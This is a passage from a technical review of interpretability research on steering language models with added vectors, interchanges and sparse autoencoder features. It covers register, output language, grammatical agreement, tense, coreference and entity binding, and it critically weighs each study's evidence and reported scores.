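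Cruz and Aji used the model's own top predictions to choose a vector for each case. Over 5,161 cases, the probability moved the right way 89.8% of the time, against 50.6% with randomly chosen vectors. The sign of the effect was therefore fairly predictable, but the average increase was only about 0.1% in relative terms, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 10.01%. The vector fed directly into the output matrix, so no later layer could interfere with it, and its direction depended on the word and the context. The results show that one can choose a helpful vector for each case, but not that a single vector would work for all of them.

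Changing one aspect of a word's meaning can also change others. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the representation of a word along scales such as beautiful–ugly and then asked the model to rate the word on a different scale. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model likely to call it soft. An experimenter who measured only beauty would miss this side effect.

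### Register and output language

Register, the level of formality, affects many word choices at once. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) studied register in Gemma 2 9B using a sparse autoencoder. This method learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The paper compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire", and found no single slang feature. Of the tokens that activated the most precise feature it highlighted, 96.6% were slang, but the feature was active on only 24% of slang tokens.

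Kialy and colleagues averaged ten features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian, then added the result as a fixed vector during generation. Formality fell as steering strength rose in all nine languages they tested, including six that were not used to find the features. This transfer is impressive, but strength predicted formality only loosely. Correlations between the two ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, so strength accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the automated judge, whose scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.62. Most of the change came from steering towards informality, and text quality fell sharply beyond a strength of 100. About 10% of completions switched language, mostly to English.

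A model's output language seems to depend on only a few features. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found fewer than five features specific to each language in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a language's top two features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but barely affected the others. English was an exception, perhaps because the model also uses English-like representations for general concepts. Even a steering vector built from one feature worked well.

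Telling the model which language to use often worked better than steering it. On a translation task with twelve target languages, Wong and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its success at producing the right language by the quality of the translation. Their vectors averaged 21.8, difference-in-means vectors 20.5 and a plain instruction 30.8. When the models had to answer questions in another language about a long English passage, the vectors scored 19.4 and the instruction only 10.8, because the instructed models mostly answered in English. Wong and colleagues searched for the layer and strength to use for each vector, as Turner and colleagues had done.

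Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, tested whether steering should shift every hidden state by the same amount. They had eight models write the last sentence of a story in a different language from the rest. The sentence had to be in the right language, well formed and closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. In preliminary tests, a difference-in-means vector worked best without rescaling, at a layer in the last third of the model. Their alternative trains a linear classifier to separate two languages, then moves each hidden state just far enough to cross the boundary, leaving states already on the target language's side unchanged.

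The variable push beat the fixed vector in five of the eight models, even though it used the same setting for every model and Michaelov and colleagues had tuned the fixed vector's layer for each one. In EuroLLM, however, the variable push worked only when steering into English or from English into Spanish. The researchers suspect that a classifier can accurately separate two languages along a direction that does not control which one the model writes.

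## Steering grammatical features

Grammar has many more test cases than the choice between "a" and "an", but most experiments on it used interchanges, which copy a coordinate from a second sentence. An interchange can show that a useful direction exists, but there is less evidence on whether a fixed push along that direction produces the intended grammar in running text.

### How CausalGym scores an intervention

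In 2024, Arora and colleagues released CausalGym, a set of 29 tasks. They adapted 28 of them from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests of whether language models assign higher probability to grammatical continuations. They ran the tasks on Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. The largest model they used has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All the sentences came from English templates.

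Each item is a minimal pair, such as "The author near the senators" (the base), which requires "is", and "The authors near the senators" (the source), which requires "are". The score for an interchange between them is the log odds-ratio:

log [ p(is)/p(are) before × p(are)/p(is) after ]

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 3% before the interchange, and 5% and 50% after it. The odds go from 20 to 1 in favour of "is" to 10 to 1 in favour of "are", which is a shift by a factor of 200, so the score is log 200, or about 5.3. The score equals the change in the logit difference between the two words, and 0 means no effect.

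A score can be positive even if the more likely verb stays the same. If the interchange had scored 2, the odds in favour of "is" would have fallen from 20:1 to about 2.7:1, and "is" would still have been more likely.

For each task, Arora and colleagues used 400 examples to find directions and 100 others to test them. They tried every layer and several positions in the sentence, kept the best position's score at each layer, and averaged these scores across layers. The scores therefore measure how well steering works when the experimenter already knows which word to intervene on.

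### Discounting the power of DAS

Arora and colleagues compared DAS with several simpler methods. One was a linear probe, which uses a linear classifier's weights as the direction. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the averages over all tasks were:

| Method | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
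| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Replacing the whole hidden state | 4.20 | 4.36 |

A score of 2.91 corresponds to an 18-fold shift in the odds, and 9.95 to about 21,000-fold. The DAS score looks suspiciously high. Replacing the whole hidden state copies all the information the source sentence has at that position, yet it had less than half the effect of DAS. DAS must therefore be pushing the output further than the source's own hidden state would.

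The control task measures how much of this comes from the search itself. Arora and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the correct next words with "dog" and "give". No rule of English connects a singular subject to "dog", so if DAS can still find a direction that produces these words, its success is weak evidence about grammar. They then subtracted the control score from the original one. DAS is the only method in the table that uses the next words to choose a direction, so this subtraction could lower its score the most.

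After the subtraction, the probe came first and DAS fell slightly behind difference in means. In the smallest models DAS kept its lead, but probes overtook it at 160 million parameters and difference in means did so at 1.4 billion. (A score rises after subtraction if the intervention shifts the odds between "dog" and "give" the wrong way.)

The correction is crude, because a search that can impose an arbitrary mapping may still find the model's own mechanism where there is one. But DAS also found effects in an untrained 1-billion-parameter model, so a high DAS score is weak evidence by itself. Difference in means is also closer to what people use for steering.

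### Agreement, licensing and filler-gap tasks

The tasks include several kinds of grammatical dependency besides agreement. In licensing, an earlier word permits a later one, as "no" permits "any". In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" stands in for a missing phrase later on. "I know what the uncle grabbed" is complete, but "I know that the uncle grabbed" still needs an object. These are the scores for some of the tasks in the largest model, with the scores after subtracting the control in brackets:

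| Example | DAS | Difference in means | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard/guards behind the managers is/are | 4.93 (3.58) | 3.44 (4.76) | 4.56 |
| The guard/guards that the customers hated is/are | 5.82 (4.40) | 4.31 (5.67) | 5.55 |
| John/Jane walked because he/she | 4.18 (3.15) | 1.37 (1.99) | 3.81 |
| The farmer/farmers behind the actors embarrassed himself/themselves | 4.03 (2.98) | 2.00 (2.43) | 4.49 |
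| No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown any/some | 10.46 (1.16) | 3.75 (4.15) | 4.03 |
| I know that/what the uncle grabbed him/. | 11.15 (1.27) | 3.41 (2.28) | 3.39 |
| I know that/who the uncle grabbed food in front of him/. | 12.97 (2.82) | 6.47 (6.04) | 6.69 |

"Any" and the filler-gap sentences appear much easier to steer than agreement in the raw distributed alignment search (DAS) scores. Accounting for the control reverses that order, so most of the apparent advantage came from the search.

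Changing the hidden state along a single direction, found by difference in means, had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole state for "any" and the filler-gap sentences. It had about three quarters of the effect for subject-verb agreement, less than half for "himself" and "themselves", and about a third for "he" and "she".

The templates probably explain part of this. If a sentence opens with either "No" or "The", the hidden state at that word depends on no earlier words, so it can take only two values. A single direction captures the whole difference between them, and an interchange there is exactly the same as adding a fixed vector. Nouns and names vary from item to item, and the difference between "guard" and "guards" may not match the difference between "farmer" and "farmers".

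Steering has more effect on the filler-gap dependencies that the model has learned better. Ranking the six filler-gap tasks by the effect of difference in means gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the unmodified model's accuracy. In the lowest-ranked task, the gap is several clauses deep. The model's accuracy there was 52%, barely above chance, so there was hardly any behaviour to steer, and even replacing the whole hidden state scored only 0.32. Distance doesn't seem to make a dependency harder to control. In the last row of the table, more words separate the filler from the gap than in the row above, yet the effect is almost twice as large.

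The agreement scores fit the prediction that a recurring category such as number should be steerable across an intervening phrase, although the phrases here are only a few words long. The pronoun task is a limited test of reference because John is the only person in "John walked because he". The model needs to use his gender but doesn't have to choose between two people, the choice required in "John promised Mary to leave".

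### Singular is not the opposite of plural

Using a difference in means may be wrong to treat singular and plural as two ends of one scale, according to Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural ones. The corresponding singular features worked less well. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

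Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and represents singular as the absence of that mark, which linguists call a privative contrast. If so, an experimenter should add or remove the plural features rather than rely on a separate singular vector. Adding and subtracting a plural vector at the same strength may also have unequal effects. Subtracting it from a plural noun removes the mark, but a singular noun has no mark to remove, so the subtraction may just move the hidden state away from states the model normally produces.

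They also found that some number-related features of plural nouns in Pythia don't affect the verb, so here too a direction that indicates number doesn't necessarily control agreement.

### The same direction in other languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction learned in one language works in another. It covers four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, fifteen languages and three constructions: subject-verb number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences with a missing object. Not every language is tested on every construction. Chinese, for example, is left out of the agreement tests because its verbs do not mark number.

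They trained a single DAS direction on, for example, English number agreement and then used it for interchanges between Italian sentences. If the direction also works in Italian, replacing the coordinate for "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" ("the man near the table") with the one from its plural counterpart should shift the verb from "è" to "sono".

The directions for all three constructions transferred across languages. In every model, their effect in other languages was significantly larger than both the effect in a control with arbitrary next words and the effect of a direction trained on a different construction. So a number direction from English should work reasonably well for number in Italian, but poorly for pronoun gender or filler-gap sentences. This suggests that steering grammar needs a separate vector for each construction, though perhaps not for each language.

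Boguraev and colleagues also tested whether the directions depended on the particular words used in training. When they replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", the number directions still clearly outperformed the control with arbitrary words. The filler-gap directions also outperformed that control, but the difference was not significant at most positions. They did not test pronouns this way because no other pair of words could reliably replace "he" and "she" in all the languages.

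Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. An increase of one standard deviation in syntactic distance lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and the position in the sentence. Language family predicted transfer less reliably.

These results make it less likely that DAS was imposing a mapping of its own, since the search did not include the Italian words. But each interchange took its coordinate from a sentence in the target language. If singular and plural Italian sentences lie closer together along the English direction than English ones do, or are centred elsewhere, a fixed vector with the right strength for English would be wrong for Italian.

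### Steering tense and aspect

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) added a fixed vector while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote whole sentences. They steered tense (past, present or future) and aspect (the differences between "drives", "is driving", "has driven" and "has been driving").

They derived a direction for each tense and aspect from labelled sentences, using a form of linear discriminant analysis, which takes the average hidden state of a category and corrects it for how much the hidden states vary in each direction. At every step of generation, they added the direction to the latest token's hidden state at one layer. They counted an attempt as successful if the finished sentence had a verb, was not repetitive, and had the intended tense or aspect according to a classifier.

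When the model only had to write a sentence, tense steering succeeded 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, and aspect steering 66% and 51%. Success rates fell when the model had to repeat a sentence or convert it to another form, ranging from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. In these tasks, the vector has to override a form that the prompt requires.

Even the high figures need some discounting. Each is the best result from a grid search over layers and steering strengths, so a first attempt would probably give a lower one. Some of the freely written sentences would also have had the intended tense without steering.

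The classifier also did not check whether the sentence kept its meaning. When asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote that the sun was shining. When steered towards the present tense, which that sentence already had, it instead wrote about a 25-year-old student, and when steered towards the future, it wrote about someone going out to buy milk. In the repetition task, Llama was supposed to copy "He has thought about this", but steering towards the past gave "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning.

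Klerings and colleagues report that selectivity, the share of attempts that changed the target property (tense or aspect) without changing the other, averaged below 50%. They take this to mean that steering tense often disturbs aspect and vice versa, even though the tense directions are nearly at right angles to the aspect directions. But failed attempts also lower selectivity. If steering succeeds only 18% of the time, selectivity cannot exceed 18%, even if none of those successes changes the other property.

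### Strength and position

Steering required strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen. Qwen's hidden states are generally longer, and in both models they grow in later layers, where the best strength also tended to be higher. Their component along the tense and aspect directions grows roughly in proportion to their length. Setting the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length should therefore carry over better between layers and models than using a raw number, though Klerings and colleagues did not test this as a way to predict the best strength.

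They also tried subtracting the direction of the sentence's original tense or aspect while adding the new one. This reduced steering success by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Steering mostly worked better when they removed only as much of the original direction as the hidden state contained, an amount that varies from token to token.

Position could decide the outcome on its own. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while the experimenters steered towards the past:

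| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The first generated token of the verb | It is snowing. |
| The last token at every step | It was a day… |
| All the verb's tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the verb's last token in the prompt | It is snowing. |

The first two rows fit how the model generates text. The model chooses "is" or "was" from the hidden state of the preceding word, "It", so steering at the verb comes too late to change that choice. When steering continued at every step, the model got "was" right but not the rest of the sentence. This part of the study covered only a few sentences, so it is stronger evidence that position can matter than that any one position is generally best.

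In CausalGym, too, the best word to intervene on changed with depth. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, information about an opening "No" moved first to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Steering at a later layer may therefore have to target a different word.

### Grammatical features in translation

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that several languages share. They trained classifiers to detect properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, and picked out the 32 features that most influenced each classifier in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

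In Llama, switching off every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61%. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. At least for the classifiers, a small set of features therefore accounts for most of the effect.

To test how the features affect the models' own output, Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish. At each step they set one feature to a multiple of the highest value they had seen it take. This often changed the gender, number or tense of the translation, but for some properties a single feature was not enough. They also had to tune the value for each property and language, and some translations degenerated.

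Like an interchange, this method sets a coordinate to a chosen value, but the value doesn't come from a source sentence, and the researchers often had to set it far outside the natural range. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier had no similar effect on what the model wrote. The shared direction may be real, but the researchers had to find its effect on generation by trial and error.

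Brinkmann and colleagues found that their interventions rarely affected other grammatical properties. Their study measured something different from the one that found low selectivity for tense and aspect, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a translation as selective if no other property changed, so an intervention that did nothing would also count as selective.

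### From one verb to a whole text

Many grammatical features, then, have a direction that causally affects the next word, and the direction for number also carries over between languages. But an interchange is a much easier test than steering a whole text, because it takes the size of the change from a matching sentence, acts at one chosen position and ends after the model predicts one word.

Adding a constant vector suits tense better than number, because a writer may want a whole paragraph in the past tense, whereas the correct number can change from one verb to the next. In "The authors are in Paris, but their publisher is in London", the first verb should be plural and the second singular. A vector strong enough to make every verb plural would get the second one wrong, even if it had worked perfectly on every CausalGym item. The experimenter would have to switch the vector on and off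 as the subject changed, which means working out each verb's subject before steering it.

None of these studies ran an interchange and a constant push on the same sentences, so it is unclear how much of an interchange's effect would remain at one fixed strength, even for a single verb. The snowing example suggests that steering a whole sentence rather than one word can cause further problems, since the vector that corrected the verb ruined the sentence when Klerings and colleagues kept applying it.

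## Coreference, control and binding

A vector that makes a model write "she" may not change who the model is writing about. Suppose a model has to continue "Sally feared Bob because", an example from *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020). If the next word is "she", it refers to Sally, and if it is "he", it refers to Bob. A vector that makes "she" more likely may have shifted the reference from Bob to Sally, or it may just raise the logit of "she" in every sentence. In the second case, it is a word-level vector like the one that turns "a" into "an".

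### Separating the word from the referent

Experiments on pronouns often give the two candidates different genders so that the pronoun reveals the referent. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on "the man admired the woman because ___ was there". BERT gave "she" a score of 0.97 and "he" a score of 0.01. This design is reasonable for studying an unmodified model but poor for studying steering, because a vector can act on the pronoun directly.

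Gendered words can also shift when they don't refer back to someone mentioned earlier. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), a model continued texts that mentioned a person. That person's gender correlated moderately with the gender of the people in the continuation, even when the continuation never referred to that person again.

A simple check is to exchange the two names:

| Sentence | Effect of a vector for the word "she" | Effect of a vector that moves the reference to the person feared |
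|---|---|---|
| Sally feared Bob because | "she" more likely | "he" more likely |
| Bob feared Sally because | "she" more likely | "she" more likely |

A stricter test uses two people of the same gender, as in "Fred feared Bob because he". The pronoun no longer shows which man it refers to, so the experimenter has to ask who "he" is or compare continuations that make sense for only one of them. Here too, the experimenter has to swap the names, because a vector might just favour "Bob". The gender task in CausalGym has only one person per sentence, so it allows neither check.

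### Steering who is to leave

Control sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" contain no pronoun, so they avoid the problem of the pronoun's form. Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. The understood subject of the second verb is the nearer noun in half of them, as in "John told Mary to leave", and the more distant noun in the rest, as in the example with "promised". A model that always picks the nearest noun therefore gets half of the sentences wrong.

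The researchers asked each model who was to leave and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two names. They also trained linear probes to read the answer from the hidden states. The largest gap between probe and model accuracy was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. On "promised" sentences, the model gave the right name 25.0% of the time, while a probe was right 90.3% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested whether steering could bring out an answer that the hidden states may already contain. They steered at layer 16, where their overall best probe for this model worked, using both the probe's weights and a difference in means. They chose the sign for each sentence so that a positive strength pointed towards the right answer. At strengths up to 5 in either direction, no answer changed, either among the 18 "promised" sentences that the model had got wrong or among the 14 "told" sentences that it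 had got right. At strengths of 3 and above, the vector mostly pushed the model towards one answer option whatever the sentence.

Activation patching changed the model's answers. Lu and colleagues replaced the hidden states at both names and at the verb "leave" with those from another sentence of the same type, the donor. To measure how much it helped if the model had answered the donor sentence correctly, they took the share of wrong answers that patching corrected with such donors and subtracted the share it corrected with donors the model had answered incorrectly.

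| Model | Layer of the best probe | Layer where patching worked best | Benefit of a good donor, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 19 |

In the two instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers later than probing did. Lu and colleagues conclude that the direction a probe can read is not the one the model uses to produce its answer.

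That may be right, but the steering test is weak evidence for it. The test covered one very small model, and steering changed nothing in 18 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. The researchers also added their vector only at layer 16. Layer 26 was the most promising, because patching worked there but did nothing useful at layer 20.

The steering vector may also have represented the verb rather than the person leaving. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs left out of its training, its accuracy on "promised" sentences fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, which is about chance, so it had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer. The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model reached 97.2% accuracy on this test, but the researchers didn't steer that model.

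The gap between hidden states and behaviour depends on the question format. When the 14-billion-parameter model chose between two options, with results averaged over both orders, it got 94% to 96% of the "promised" sentences right, compared with 58% and 79% in the two main formats. The small model rose from 25% to between 50% and 65%. So a fixed vector failed here under poor conditions, which is little evidence about whether one could succeed under better ones.

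### Binding identifiers

Better evidence comes from simpler tasks, in which the model has to track which attribute belongs to whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. Training can't supply Bob's location, so the model has to link Bob to Thailand from the passage and keep that pair separate from Alice and France.

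Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding identifier. In their account, the hidden state at each person or country is a sum:

h = (vector for the word) + (vector for the identifier)

If so, the difference in means between second-mentioned and first-mentioned countries should equal the difference between the two identifiers. Adding it to the first country in a new passage and subtracting it from the second should swap their identifiers, so that the model connects Alice with Thailand and Bob with France.

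This worked almost perfectly in LLaMA 30B, over 100 passages:

| Intervention | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors at the countries | 98% | 100% |

The fourth row is especially convincing because adding more vectors made the people and countries match again and restored the right answers. If the vectors had merely damaged the hidden states, adding more would have made the answers worse.

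Feng and Steinhardt's result is the main evidence that steering can affect processing that links distant words. The same vectors worked in passages with different names and countries, and they changed which name went with which country rather than favouring one answer everywhere. A vector added to every token hardly changes which earlier token an attention head selects, but Feng and Steinhardt avoided this problem by adding their vectors only at chosen tokens. The identifier also turns "mentioned first" and "mentioned second" into categories that recur in every passage, so a fixed vector can represent them.

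The intervention still required much more than ordinary steering. Feng and Steinhardt changed the hidden states at every layer, not just one, and had to know where the people and countries appeared in each passage. Each passage also contained only two person-country pairs.

The identifier does not seem to be just the word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that the two people swapped places for the purposes of attention, the answers hardly changed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found instead that the hidden states encode the order of mention, which it calls an ordering identifier. Moving a person's or object's hidden state along a single component changed which attribute the model retrieved.

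Whether a model develops reusable labels like these seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA and ABB. They swapped the average hidden states for the roles A and B at one token, in all layers. In models trained with a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, this almost always changed the answer to the one for the other pattern. With 100 tokens it did so only 5% of the time, even though the model had learned the task. Training on ten patterns instead of two, still with 100 tokens, raised the rate to 95%. So good performance on a task doesn't guarantee that a fixed vector can control it.

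### Pointers and addresses

How does a model use these labels to find an answer? Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama 3 70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is about Carla and the cup, the computation runs as follows:

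1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states at the characters and containers hold their ordering identifiers, such as "second character" and "second container".
2. By layers 33 to 38, copies of these identifiers are at the token "coffee", where they serve as an address.
3. The question also mentions Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 copies of their identifiers have reached the final token, where they serve as a pointer.
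4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the identifier "second drink", which stays at the final token until about layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this identifier acts as a new pointer and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each match a lookback. The matching path finds the right token and the value path carries its content forward.

A lookback depends on whether two copies agree, so changing both in the same way has no effect. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged the identifiers at the characters and containers, the change spread to both the pointer and the address, and the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only when they also froze the hidden states at the drinks, which kept the address as it was. For the same reason, exchanging the identifiers of both people and countries restored the right answers in the earlier experiment.

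Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested the match between queries and keys with fixed vectors. In their prompts, a rabbit is in box R, a sock is in box S and a toy is in box T, and then someone swaps the contents of two boxes. In the heads that locate the right pair, they computed the average query and the average key for each binding identifier, then added the difference between two identifiers' averages to the queries, the keys or both. The table gives the percentage of 300 cases in which a head's strongest attention moved from the original identifier to the other one.

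| Model | Random vector | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 47 | 31 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 1 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 6 | 36 | 27 |

Gemma 2 9B behaved as the matching account predicts. Shifting either the queries or the keys redirected attention, and shifting both mostly cancelled the effect. The Llama models responded only to shifts in the keys, and shifting both did not cancel the effect. A fixed vector can therefore redirect attention to a different item, but even the best vector did so less than half the time, and a vector for the queries would not have worked in three of the four models.

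### Longer lists

Order of mention is enough to tell two people in a passage apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that it becomes unreliable when there are twenty, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Their test relies on two carefully matched texts. The original reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the final token's hidden state from this second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the original. The new answer depends on what the hidden state was carrying:

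- A positional mechanism carries "the second pair", which in the original gives "jam".
- A lexical mechanism carries "the pair containing Ann", which gives "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself, "pie".

The model needs a reflexive pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about the "tea" that comes after it. To check that the pointer wasn't just the answer word, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original never mentions. The model did not answer "cod", presumably because the original text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. One layer later, when the model had already retrieved the word, the same transplant did produce "cod".

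In lists of twenty groups, position largely decided the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this with a formula for the logit of the candidate in group i:

Y_i = w_pos·N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex·[i = i_L] + w_ref·[i = i_R]

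Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms favour. The first term is a bell curve, wider for groups in the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 for a single group and 0 for all others. On one task in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all candidates as equally likely.

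Steering with these signals therefore involves a trade-off between reusability and precision. The positional signal is reusable, because every list has a second item, but in a long list it is too imprecise to pick out one person reliably. The lexical and reflexive signals are precise, but they are tied to a particular word, so a vector that encodes "Ann" is useful only in texts about Ann.

The problem gets worse with distance. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse as the text grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. CausalGym found no such decline for agreement and filler-gap dependencies, but it tested much shorter distances.

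### A grid of cells

A person can have several attributes, so a model must also keep track of which relation each one belongs to. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" has entity index 2 because Jose comes second, and relation index 2 because the place of residence comes after the place of origin.

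Dai and colleagues looked for directions that predict the entity and relation indices from the hidden state at each attribute. Two to five dimensions were enough in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the results were clearest around layer 15. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes form a rough grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers moved the hidden state at an attribute such as "Berlin" across it in small steps. They then had the model complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to", which requires inferring the relation from the example. The model's top answer changed abruptly at the borders between cells, although the logits changed smoothly. Each attribute's logit was highest at the centre of its own cell and decreased with distance from it.

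The winning answer changes abruptly on the grid, just as "is" gives way to "are" where their logits cross. The grid differs in that each logit has a peak. A stronger push towards the plural should, within limits, keep favouring the plural, but on the grid a push that is too strong can carry the hidden state past the second person's cell and into the third's. Strength therefore helps determine which person the model selects, and doubling it may produce a different answer rather than a larger effect.

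Dai and colleagues also steered with fixed vectors. They averaged the difference in grid coordinates between one index and the next, converted the average back into a full-length vector, and added it to a token's activations in layers 10 to 20. This lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer one step along in all five domains they tested, including countries, cities and occupations. The main results are average logits, so they don't show how often the model's answer changed.

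The grid's position differs between domains. Directions fitted to one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another until the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two domains. If that difference is the same for every cell and later layers adjust for it, a vector that moves a hidden state by one cell should still work in the new domain, but setting the state to a cell's absolute coordinates would not.

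Dai and colleagues note that their texts are synthetic. In a collection of real documents, they could identify the grid only in passages that resembled their training examples.

### Singular and plural pronouns

None of these binding experiments required the model to interpret a pronoun. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), which mainly examined Qwen3 1.7B, comes closest. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a natural next word is "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", the natural word is "her", since people don't usually wave at bikes.

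By patching values from the "bike" sentences into the "sister" sentences, Dang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that affect the probability of "them":

- Pronoun interpretation heads link earlier mentions of the same person. One in layer 13 attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John".
- Plurality formation heads, such as one in layer 17, attend to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" when its parts make a plausible group. They attend much less to the second person if "with" replaces "and", which also makes the model less likely to write "them".
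- Pronoun selection heads, in layer 23, attend to both Mary and the sister before "them", but mainly to Mary before "her".

Replacing the keys or values of the pronoun selection heads at "sister" made "them" much less likely, while replacing their query at the final token had no effect. A vector for plural reference might therefore work best at the second noun. But patching can't reveal the importance of something that is the same in both inputs, and the query may have had no effect only because the two sentences end in the same words and require the same kind of search.

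The confound between word and referent applies here too, because the outcome measured was the probability of "them". A change from "them" to "her" shows that the model no longer refers to the pair, but "her" could mean either Mary or her sister. The heads' attention suggests that it means Mary, though attention alone doesn't prove it. Number is also a recurring category, so steering from "her" to "them" should be easier than steering from Mary to her sister. Dang and colleagues did not add fixed vectors, so neither prediction has been tested in this circuit.

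### Token, layer and coordinates

To steer a reference, an experimenter must specify which token to change, at which layer, and along which coordinates. Steering a topic requires much less precision, since the topic vector can often be added to every token.

The right token to steer depends on whether the experimenter wants to change the people or attributes in the passage, or what the model matches against them. In the cell-based study, a vector worked at the person named in the question, at the example answer or at the final token. In the box experiments by Oh and Demberg, patching the full stop after the swap had much less effect than patching the final token, because the model mostly applies the swap when it retrieves the answer. Changing the people or attributes in the passage is harder, because the experimenter must first find them. With two people, the experimenter must also add the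 vector to one and subtract it from the other, since adding it to both leaves the difference between their labels unchanged. In free text, this requires working out who is who before steering.

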